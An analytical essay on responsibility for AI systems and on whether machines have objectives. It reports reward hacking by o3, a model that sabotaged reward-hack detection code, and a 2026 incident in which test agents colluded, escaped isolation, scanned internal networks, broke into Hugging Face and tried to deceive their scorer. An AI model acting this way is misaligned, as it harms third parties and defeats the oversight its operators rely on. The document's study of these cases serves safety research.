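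MYCIN would not meet Bechtel's standard for responsibility, since people had written all its rules. Samuel's checkers program came a little closer, because it adjusted its weights according to its results. But blaming someone usually involves more than recognising that he has beliefs, because we also expect him to understand the complaint and perhaps to apologise or make amends. Penalising a learning program only changes its weights, which may fix the program but does nothing for the person it injured. Even if Bechtel was right, the program's owners would still be responsible, just as an employer is not excused because an employee can think.

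Andreas Matthias drew a bleaker conclusion in 2004. He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they know enough about its behaviour to control it. A machine that keeps learning in use may do things its makers and operators could not have predicted, so they cannot fairly be held responsible for those things. The machine cannot be held responsible either, which leaves what Matthias called the responsibility gap. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) describes the same difficulty with automated decisions generally, where people are tempted to hold the institution or the developers accountable but struggle to make a clear case against either.

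Matthias moves too quickly from particular acts to kinds of act. A zookeeper who lets a tiger out can't predict whom it will attack, but she knows it may attack someone, so she is to blame if it does. Likewise, a company may know that a learning program makes serious mistakes without being able to predict the next one. The responsibility gap is real only where nobody could reasonably have foreseen even the kind of harm, and in such cases people are often blameless for accidents with ordinary machines too.

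Later writers have mostly tried to close the responsibility gap or divide it into several. The philosopher Deborah Johnson replied in 2015 that whether a gap opens depends on how people decide to assign responsibility, which technology does not determine. In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four gaps, including one in blame and one in the ability to explain a decision to the public; closing one can leave another open. The European Union's 2024 directive on product liability, which member states must apply from December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of fault and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning. That should help victims obtain compensation, though they may still not learn why the program did what it did.

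People may also close the gap unfairly by blaming a person when an automated system fails. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for such a person, after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash. An article on AIhub adds that these people also prevent many failures by constantly correcting the system, which then gets the credit for being reliable. Collins had noticed the same thing about users of pocket calculators. The operator at Tyler could easily have become a crumple zone if Hager had not asked her to help him reproduce the fault.

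### A dog and its owner

Suppose a dog bites a postman. The dog cannot apologise or pay, so its owner has to answer for the bite. But the danger need not have come from the owner's purposes, since he may only have wanted company. If the dog bit because the postman trod on its tail, a warning sign may be enough. If it attacks strangers, it will look for a hole in the fence, and the owner will have to train it, muzzle it or give it up. Under an old common-law rule, an owner was liable if he knew his dog was inclined to bite, so a court had to consider the dog's disposition to decide what the owner owed.

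Even if only people are responsible, it does not follow that only people's purposes are dangerous. Someone injured by a dog can use the claim about responsibility to decide whom to sue, but finding the source of the danger requires examining the dog and the fence as well as the owner.

The Therac-25 case supports part of this. Nobody at AECL wanted to burn patients, yet engineers had to change the machine itself. But it had no disposition like the dog's, and its software did not try to get around the interlocks once they were fitted.

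Suppose that a later machine plans treatments, learns from its results, and gains a point for each treatment it completes but loses one for each safety stop. It might learn that narrow beams seldom trigger the stop, and choose them even for tumours that need wide ones. The manager who chose the score is still to blame, as AECL's managers were. But another interlock of the same kind would only give the program something else to avoid, so somebody has to change the score. A badly chosen score is a mistake in what people require of the software. Leveson and Turner observed that most computer-related accidents come from such mistakes, and that the Therac-25's coding errors were unusual.

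Several arguments of the period fail to distinguish responsibility from the source of danger. Samuel claimed that a machine's intentions are only its programmer's, and objected to blaming computers for human failings. Both points could be true of the treatment program, and patients would still receive the wrong beams. Melman's remark that men are captives only of other men has the same weakness if it is meant to show that the equipment needs no attention. Winograd and Flores's argument about commitment avoids this error, but a reader would make it by concluding that a program that cannot promise anything cannot work toward anything either.

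Kuipers insisted that people be held responsible for what computers do, precisely because computers can act in ways nobody anticipated. Weizenbaum blamed people for obeying programs that no one understood, and he also thought the programs themselves were dangerous.

People can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that if the danger is in the machine, the people around it are less to blame. Nissenbaum's clerk does this when he blames the computer. Some recent philosophers and sociologists describe AI systems as moral agents because they think nobody can otherwise understand what the technology contributes. Fritz, Brandt and colleagues oppose this view. The dog is a counterexample to it, since a trainer can study its temper closely without thinking it guilty of anything.

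Winner worries about a lethal program in the same chapter where he complains that complex systems let people escape responsibility. The common claim about the six critics often rests on the inference that a critic who blamed designers and institutions saw no danger in the machine, which would misread Winner.

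## Reasons for leaving a machine's objectives out of the account

Winner asked what would stop a program from becoming lethal, and Turkle quoted Bettelheim's question about machines' own ends. Otherwise, the six critics wrote very little about what effects a machine's objective might have. They may have been interested in other things, but four reasons could justify the omission. People still give all four, though only some appear in the critics' texts.

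| Premises | Conclusion | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| An objective is dangerous only in a machine that can pursue it as conditions change. No machine of the time could do much of that. | Critics of existing machines can leave objectives out. | A reconstruction, though Samuel came close when he denied that machines have a will |
| A machine has a goal only because people describe it that way. A description does nothing to the machine. | Critics should study the people who do the describing. | Woolgar came close to the first premise; the second is a reconstruction |
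| People in charge of machines want to avoid blame. Talk of a machine's aims helps them do so. | Critics should avoid such talk. | Samuel, Weizenbaum and Winner all complained about excuses of this kind; the conclusion is mostly implicit |
| Time and money for studying harm are limited. Harm from institutions is nearer and better evidenced. | Critics should study institutions first. | It fits what Winner and Weizenbaum chose to write about, but as an argument it is a reconstruction |

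### Machines too weak to be dangerous

It was sensible to leave objectives out in 1985 because machines could do so little. MYCIN printed advice that a doctor could ignore, and Merlin played tic-tac-toe. AI researchers soon produced an exception in Weld and Etzioni's softbots, which had goals and could delete people's files. A critic could fairly answer that a lost file mattered less than a lost job on a tomato farm. But a critic who says this accepts that softbots had objectives and argues only that they could do little harm with them, so the argument fails once machines can do more.

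The strongest current version of this argument is *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), by a political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to see large models, such as the language models behind chatbots, as intelligent agents. Agents perceive and act on a changing world, revise their ideas about it and form new goals, while large models "simply sample and generate text and images." They accept that an artificial system could one day do what brains do, but think existing attempts, such as those in robotics, are very far from it.

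That is a demanding standard, and a machine can be dangerous without meeting it. Wiener's war machine never forms a new goal, but it is dangerous if it is good at reaching the one it was given.

### What o3 did for a score

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then often train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Whoever writes the scoring program chooses a measure, as the designer of the cleaning agent did.

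In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. "Reward hacking" means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. METR found it in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7 percent) of OpenAI's model o3 on general software tasks, and in 39 of 128 runs (30 percent) on research tasks, such as making a program run faster. METR suggested that the rate might be higher on the research tasks because the model could read the whole scoring program. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two sets of tasks also differed in other ways.

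o3 had not misunderstood what people wanted. When METR asked it whether one of these strategies fitted the user's intentions, it answered no ten times out of ten. Telling it not to cheat made little difference on the task where METR tried this. There was a much more serious case in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into the company Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked.

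Researchers disagree about whether to call this pursuing a goal. Nobody told o3 to raise the score by any means, and METR did not show that the model represents such an aim internally. It may have only habits that earned points in training. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on "scheming" by AI systems, meaning the covert pursuit of unwanted goals, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They thought researchers in both fields had relied too much on anecdotes and attributed human traits too quickly. Their warning is fair, but it applies less to METR's main result, which is a count of runs and does not depend on what o3 was thinking.

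Farrell and Shalizi (2026) raise another objection in *AI as social technology*, that language models are not optimizers, although optimizers adjust the models' parameters during training. They are right that training a system on a score does not by itself make it seek that score. They add that models tend to become "hot messes" as they go on reasoning, citing *The Hot Mess of AI* by Alexander Hägele and colleagues (2026).

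Hägele and colleagues asked whether a model that fails does so consistently, as it would if it were pursuing a wrong aim, or haphazardly. They split its error into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose a café needs 100 loaves a day. One program always orders 120. Another orders 80 on half the days and 120 on the rest. Both are wrong by 20 loaves every day, so their average squared error is 400. The first program's error is all bias, so its incoherence is 0, and it behaves as if its goal were a surplus. The second program orders 100 on average, so its error is all variance, its incoherence is 1, and its orders don't suggest any goal.

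The longer the models in the study reasoned and acted, the more of their error came from variance. This is evidence against assuming that every failing model is patiently pursuing a hidden aim. But Hägele and colleagues did not conclude that objectives are unimportant. They expected accidents to be more common and steady pursuit of a wrong aim to be less common, and thought this made research on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important.

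"Goal" is therefore a reasonable word for what METR saw, at least for predicting behaviour. Someone who expected o3 to pursue points would have watched it most closely where it could read the scoring program, while thinking of it as a kind of library catalogue would have given them little reason to. So by 2025, critics could no longer justify leaving objectives out by saying that no machine had one.

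### Intentions made for an audience

Even if machines' objectives can do harm, they may exist only in people's descriptions. Woolgar stopped short of saying so, but the computer scientist Phoebe Sengers was more definite in *Practices for a Machine Culture* (1999). She calls "agent" a metaphor that people apply to a program when they find it helpful, or attractive to funders, to think of the program as an independent and fairly intelligent being.

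In *Schizophrenia and Narrative in Artificial Agents* (2004), Sengers, who also built agents, describes a problem that had troubled AI researchers in the 1990s. Many built an agent from separate behaviours, such as sleeping or hunting, and had it switch to whichever was most appropriate. As they added behaviours, the agent began to jump between them for no reason that a viewer could see. Sengers called this schizophrenia, a comparison she borrowed from the psychiatrist R. D. Laing, who had complained that psychiatrists made patients incomprehensible by reducing them to lists of symptoms.

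Sengers took her remedy from the psychologist Jerome Bruner, who had argued that people understand intentional behaviour by fitting it into a story. She concluded that an agent should show viewers why it is changing what it does. She built a system for this, the Expressivator, and tried it on an animated character called the Patient, a discarded lamp that lives in a kind of institution under a bullying Overseer.

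In one scene, the Patient is reading the daily schedule when the Overseer comes up behind it to make it exercise. Without the Expressivator's additions, the Patient begins exercising as soon as it senses the Overseer, which is correct but baffling to watch. With the additions, the Patient glances at the Overseer and goes back to reading. Then it gives a start, looks back again, checks the clock and the schedule, whirls to face the Overseer and exercises frantically, slowing down as the Overseer leaves.

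The Expressivator does this with "transitions," each of which has two parts. The first checks for a reason to change behaviour and, when it finds one, records the old behaviour, the new one and the reason, such as "afraid_of_overseer." The second uses this record to choose movements that express the reason. The program also tracks what viewers have probably understood so far, since they need to see the lamp bang its head a few times before they realise what it is doing.

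Sengers had worried that she would need a transition for every possible change between behaviours. Eight main behaviours allow 56 such changes, but she needed only 15 transitions, partly because some worked from any starting point and partly because many changes made no practical sense.

It is less clear whether audiences understood the Patient any better. Sengers admitted that poor animation sometimes made its movements hard to read. The acknowledgements of her doctoral thesis, *Anti-Boxology* (Sengers 1998), mention a user study that never took place. So she had no measurements of how viewers interpreted the Patient, though she had shown that programmers could build such an agent.

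Sengers's work was an early and serious attempt to describe AI as both a social artifact and a goal-directed agent. Her agent, the Patient, selects its behaviour from what it senses. But Sengers also regarded an agent as a message from a designer to an audience, and held that nobody could evaluate it without considering its makers, viewers and funders, which in her case included the US Office of Naval Research.

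The two versions of the Patient are also a good test of the claim that goals are only ascribed. In this scene, both versions switch from reading to exercising when the Overseer arrives. Viewers of one may see dread and a dawning realisation, while viewers of the other see a twitch. They ascribe different things because the display differs, but the switch itself comes from a rule in the program that would work the same way with nobody watching.

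Sengers could make the display match the rule because she wrote both. The stored reason that changed the Patient's behaviour also selected the movements that expressed that reason. Nobody writes such a reason into a trained language model, and training may also have shaped the model's answer when someone asks why it did something.

A defender of Woolgar has a good reply that nobody could have given in the 1990s. It comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They gave a model documents about reward hacking and then trained it on coding tasks whose scoring it could exploit. The model learned to exploit the scoring and also began to misbehave in other tests. For example, when asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken that code 12 percent of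 the time.

In another version of the experiment, the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the scoring was acceptable in this setting. The model still exploited it almost every time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. How the researchers described the exploit therefore affected what else the model learned. The premise that a description has no effect on a machine is false, and sociologists of attribution have something to contribute to the study of machine objectives.

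### Machine aims as an excuse

The worry about excuses appears often in the critics' texts, and later events support it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard the case of a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about a refund. According to the tribunal, the airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay.

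Farrell and Shalizi report a similar excuse from American politics. One of them asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the federal government, whether dismissing many expert staff would harm national security. The person answered that artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026 and that most of the jobs would have to be cut anyway. The excuse depends on what machines will be able to do, and it would work just as well if they had no aims.

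Talking about a machine's objective can also make it harder for a company to excuse itself. Saying that o3 exploits its scoring raises the questions of who trained it, on what scores, and who decided to release it, whereas a company that insists its model is only a neutral tool can blame the customer for misusing it. A critic can describe a machine's aim and still hold its owner to account, but cannot control how other people use the description. Air Canada's lawyers, for example, would presumably have welcomed an expert who called the airline's chatbot an agent.

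Warnings about machines can do more harm than excuses. The Technology and Society article suggests that a warning can start a race to build the thing it warns about. Its example is the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939, most of which the physicist Leo Szilard had written. The letter warned that a nuclear chain reaction might soon make extremely powerful bombs possible, and it helped start the American bomb project. Germany, whose progress had prompted the warning, never made a sustained effort to build a bomb.

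That is a good reason to think hard about whom to warn and what to ask them to do, but silence would not have changed the physics. A critic who keeps quiet about machine objectives for fear of the consequences should at least know whether the danger is real, and somebody has to study it to find out.

### Nearer harms

Explaining most of the harm that large systems have done does not require a theory of machine objectives. Nineteenth-century grain traders in Chicago sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. In Farrell and Shalizi's retelling, grain elevator owners could buy lower-quality wheat from farmers, mix in enough good wheat to reach a better grade, and sell it at the higher price. Farmers felt robbed but had trouble organising against something that looked so technical. In Maoist China, provincial officials greatly overstated their harvests. The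 central government took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

These cases are a strong reason to study institutions first, but they do not show that critics can ignore machines. The danger with the most evidence is not always the largest. For example, atomic bombs had not hurt anyone as of August 1939.

The argument also depends on the assumption that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another. Farrell and colleagues write that the story of superintelligent agents "actively distracts from the real problems." The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about existential threat made participants more concerned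 about that threat but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried more about the immediate harms throughout.

This is good evidence about newspaper readers, although they saw only a few headlines. It provides little evidence about legislators or research funders, among whom the competition is more likely to be real because a grant can be spent only once.

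### Both descriptions in 2025 and 2026

More recently, Farrell and colleagues have given a detailed account of AI as a social artifact, comparing large models to markets. A price condenses what thousands of producers and buyers know, so people can act on that knowledge without learning most of the details. A large model similarly condenses writing and pictures. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through the machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

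The comparison raises specific questions for Farrell and colleagues. Models are most accurate about whatever is common in their training data, so they may make culture more uniform. Writers need distributors, but distributors profit by paying them as little as possible, and a few companies own the largest models. Editors, libel laws and deposit insurance helped make earlier technologies of this kind tolerable, and people had to work hard to get them.

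The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a related view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations adapt slowly to inventions. *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the text of a talk by Farrell published on Programmable Mutter, describes their paper and *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, as central to much recent debate.

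Narayanan and Kapoor also answer the argument about badly chosen goals. They think a company would not let a system make important decisions until it had handled less important ones reliably, and that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail at that stage.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend the opposite position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow a model by adjusting billions of numbers and cannot read its aims from those numbers. They say that training a model to succeed at hard tasks will make it behave as if it wants things, and that those things will only loosely match what its trainers rewarded. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar supplied energy, and people then invented sweeteners that supply almost none. They conclude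 that a machine far more capable than people would kill everyone in pursuing its odd aims, and they want governments to stop anyone from building one.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues share the fear but propose a technical alternative, a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities but would have no goals of its own to pursue in the world.

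Much of this disagreement is about emphasis. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept everything Farrell and colleagues say about prices, job applications and who owns the models. Farrell and colleagues think a large model is already a device for organising what people have found out, which is fairly close to Bengio's Scientist AI. Both groups could support keeping large models that way.

Farrell and colleagues disagree with Bengio and colleagues about what developers are building. Farrell and colleagues say that "scaling," which means using more data and computing power, will not turn large models into agents. METR's findings do not refute that, because o3 had also been through reinforcement learning, a different kind of training. But companies now sell models with that training and give them tools for operating other software. Bengio and colleagues are worried about that combination, and a comparison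 with library catalogues does not fit it well.

Another factual disagreement is whether a bad objective would become apparent while little was at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it would. Yudkowsky and Soares think a system may behave well until it is powerful enough for its aims to matter, when it will be too late to correct them. The case of o3 partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since METR's staff noticed some of its reward hacking in tests before the model went on sale, but OpenAI released it anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that a chatbot that also writes code is not in charge of anything vital. Their argument still depends on companies holding back a system that fails such a test, and a company with competitors may not do so.

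## An incident of 2026 under both descriptions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. The harm came during a test, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect tests to expose a bad objective before much is at stake. The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the longer technical report that OpenAI released with it, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote after six days at OpenAI's offices.

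### What happened

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. Each task names a vulnerability in a program, and the agent must exploit it to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents. It intended each one to work alone, without internet access.

About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, running code on dozens of its servers and downloading four private code repositories. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

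METR concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scoring program in their written reasoning, and 89 showed interest there in solutions or other agents' attempts. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The disagreement matters little, because most of these agents showed both interests and, on either account, they were trying to pass a test.

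Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached its data. On 19 July an alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems, which agents had also been attacking. Staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked the company to cancel them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible. Hugging Face had already cancelled credentials on OpenAI's list while dealing with the break-in.

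OpenAI stopped the tests, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model. It has since isolated its test environments more strictly. It also now requires automatic monitoring of the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests.

### The work of an institution

ExploitGym's creators wrote the tasks and estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the programs were impossible to attack in the required way. OpenAI decided how to run them. It wanted to measure its models' full capability, so it switched off the filters that block dangerous requests from customers and gave some agents far more computing time than its products allow. It had programs that scanned models' reasoning for signs of trouble but did not run them on these tests. All the agents fetched software from one shared store, which they also used to leave messages for one another.

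OpenAI had several warnings before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, one left a note in the store asking other agents for a missing file | No known response |
| Late May | Some reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed this and some of the messages |
| 27 June | Some scanned OpenAI's internal network | On-call staff traced this to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
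| 4 July | Their activity put the store out of action | Staff rebuilt the store, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July |

The on-call staff recognised on 27 June that agents were using the store as a message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the outage a week later did not realise this. Apparently the people who decided whether testing was safe had not seen the messages.

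OpenAI says its controls balanced security against usefulness, because some tests needed access to software. Competition with other companies may also have encouraged a quick restart, but METR could not investigate this because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards and OpenAI's handling of the incident. METR was under some pressure too. OpenAI set the dates METR could examine and could remove non-public information from its report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models. It also admits that a worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected how it wrote the report, though it stands by its conclusions.

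Politicians called the company, not the agents, to account. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and said it was reckless to have continued testing after the behaviour came to light. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that, at a Senate hearing on 30 September, he described agents as "a product" and said their makers should answer for serious harm. He has proposed a law that would make companies liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. Unlike Nissenbaum's strict liability, this law would require proof of recklessness, which would make a victim's case harder. In this case, the advice of 27 June would presumably be important evidence.

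One remedy that follows from this description is to give particular people the duty to stop a test. OpenAI has done something similar by expecting staff to pause the activity after the most serious kind of alert, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though it improved its monitors already knowing what to look for.

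Missing safeguards explain why nobody stopped the agents, but not why hundreds of them spent days on an attack when most already had the answers they needed.

### The work of agents serving an objective

OpenAI's scoring program passed any agent that submitted the right flag. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject a flag they had not earned. They therefore spent days looking for ways to deceive this check, which OpenAI's version did not include, and went to Hugging Face largely for clues about it.

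If an agent thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the scorer makes this check, it will expect submitting the flag at once to have a 10 percent chance of success. If it also thinks that information from Hugging Face might raise this to 15 percent, and breaking in has no downside for it, then an agent that maximises expected utility will break in. In fact, submitting the flag at once was certain to succeed. The cleaning agent collected more dirt by tipping out the plant pot, but these agents gained nothing from the attack. Predicting their behaviour required knowing what they believed about the scoring as well as how it worked.

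The impossible tasks mattered because they left agents with no honest way to pass. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents thought that whatever might help them pass was outside, so they had a reason to get out that had nothing to do with freedom, a motive missing from Vinge's story of the prisoner.

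A test of this kind measures a model without changing it, so the agents must have acquired their habits earlier. OpenAI thinks training partly caused them. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and earned a high reward, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings in this way increasingly often during a training run that contributed to the research model. The explanation is plausible, but only OpenAI has examined it. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, but METR's own agreement with OpenAI left that question out.

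This description suggests changing what training rewards. OpenAI says it is making more use of scoring programs that give agents credit for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It will have to make sure agents do not learn to call every hard task broken.

Some of the agents gave up their own chance of passing to help others, which an agent that only wanted a high score would not have done. METR describes agents that recruited others for experiments that would probably make them fail, such as disabling the program they were supposed to attack. One agent that still had a very large allowance of computing time agreed to end its run early so that the rest could learn about the scorer. OpenAI suspects that habits of cooperation carried over from training in which agents worked together on shared tasks. The agents may have been pursuing the group's success more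 than their own, but nobody had specified that objective either.

### The critics' ideas applied

The critics' main texts are decades older than the attack, so applying them takes some guesswork. Winner's thesis does not require intent. Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack another company, but its arrangements for the test still settled who would bear the risk. OpenAI got the measurements, while Hugging Face and its users were exposed to a danger without being consulted. The thesis fits less well with what followed the outage, because the agents adapted, whereas Moses's bridges could not have switched to another way of stopping buses. OpenAI rebuilt the store on 6 July, and by 8 July agents had a new message board.

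In Latour's terms, OpenAI's program of action was for each agent to solve its task alone, using the vulnerability named in the task. OpenAI delegated the job of keeping agents apart to the barriers between them, but relied on written instructions to make them use the named vulnerability, much as the research centre in Paris relied on a notice to keep its door shut. The message board was an antiprogram devised by machines, whereas only people devised antiprograms in the seat belt contest. Agents also delegated work to one another, and one sent out hundreds of assignments.

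Latour's Berlin key, which a tenant can get back only by locking the door, suggests that OpenAI should have built the second requirement into the scoring program. That would have made the test more accurate but would not have prevented the attack, because the agents already believed the scorer enforced the rule. They set out to study the scorer instead of complying with it as the tenant complies with the lock.

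Woolgar would want to know how METR came to write that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" an interest in the scorer. The records were too long for people to read, so METR used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack, to sort the attackers' reasoning into motives. METR reported the results without having had time to check them carefully. METR noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacker had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine diagnostics, and an analysing agent suggested this might be less worrying because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

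That is a good reason for caution, but the word "motivated" may still help with prediction. Someone who thought the agents were interested in the scorer would expect them to lose interest in Hugging Face if they found nothing about the scorer there. One of the main organising agents did seem to lose interest at that point. But its record ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of computing time.

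The choice of words also affected how the public heard about the attack. In July Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn’t know it was hacking." METR later found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task and then continued. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A reader can use that line to predict what the agent will do next, just as Laura could predict Merlin's play from her complaint that it was trying to make her lose. Another agent's "OH MY GOD!" on finding the message board may move the reader, but it is more like the noise that Alex took for gloating and is much less useful for predicting what the agent will do.

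Weizenbaum's warning about programs nobody understands applies here, though not for the reason he gave. Unlike the program in the benefits office, which could give no reasons for its decisions, these agents wrote theirs down, often quite frankly, but there was too much to read. METR had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words long, and the agents it used to analyse them produced well over a thousand pages that its staff could only spot-check.

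Chris Painter, METR's president, told the senators that this is a general problem. He said that agents work so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). OpenAI's new monitoring works this way. But its 30-minute rule does not require staff to understand what the agents are doing before stopping them, and the staff on call on 27 June had no such rule.
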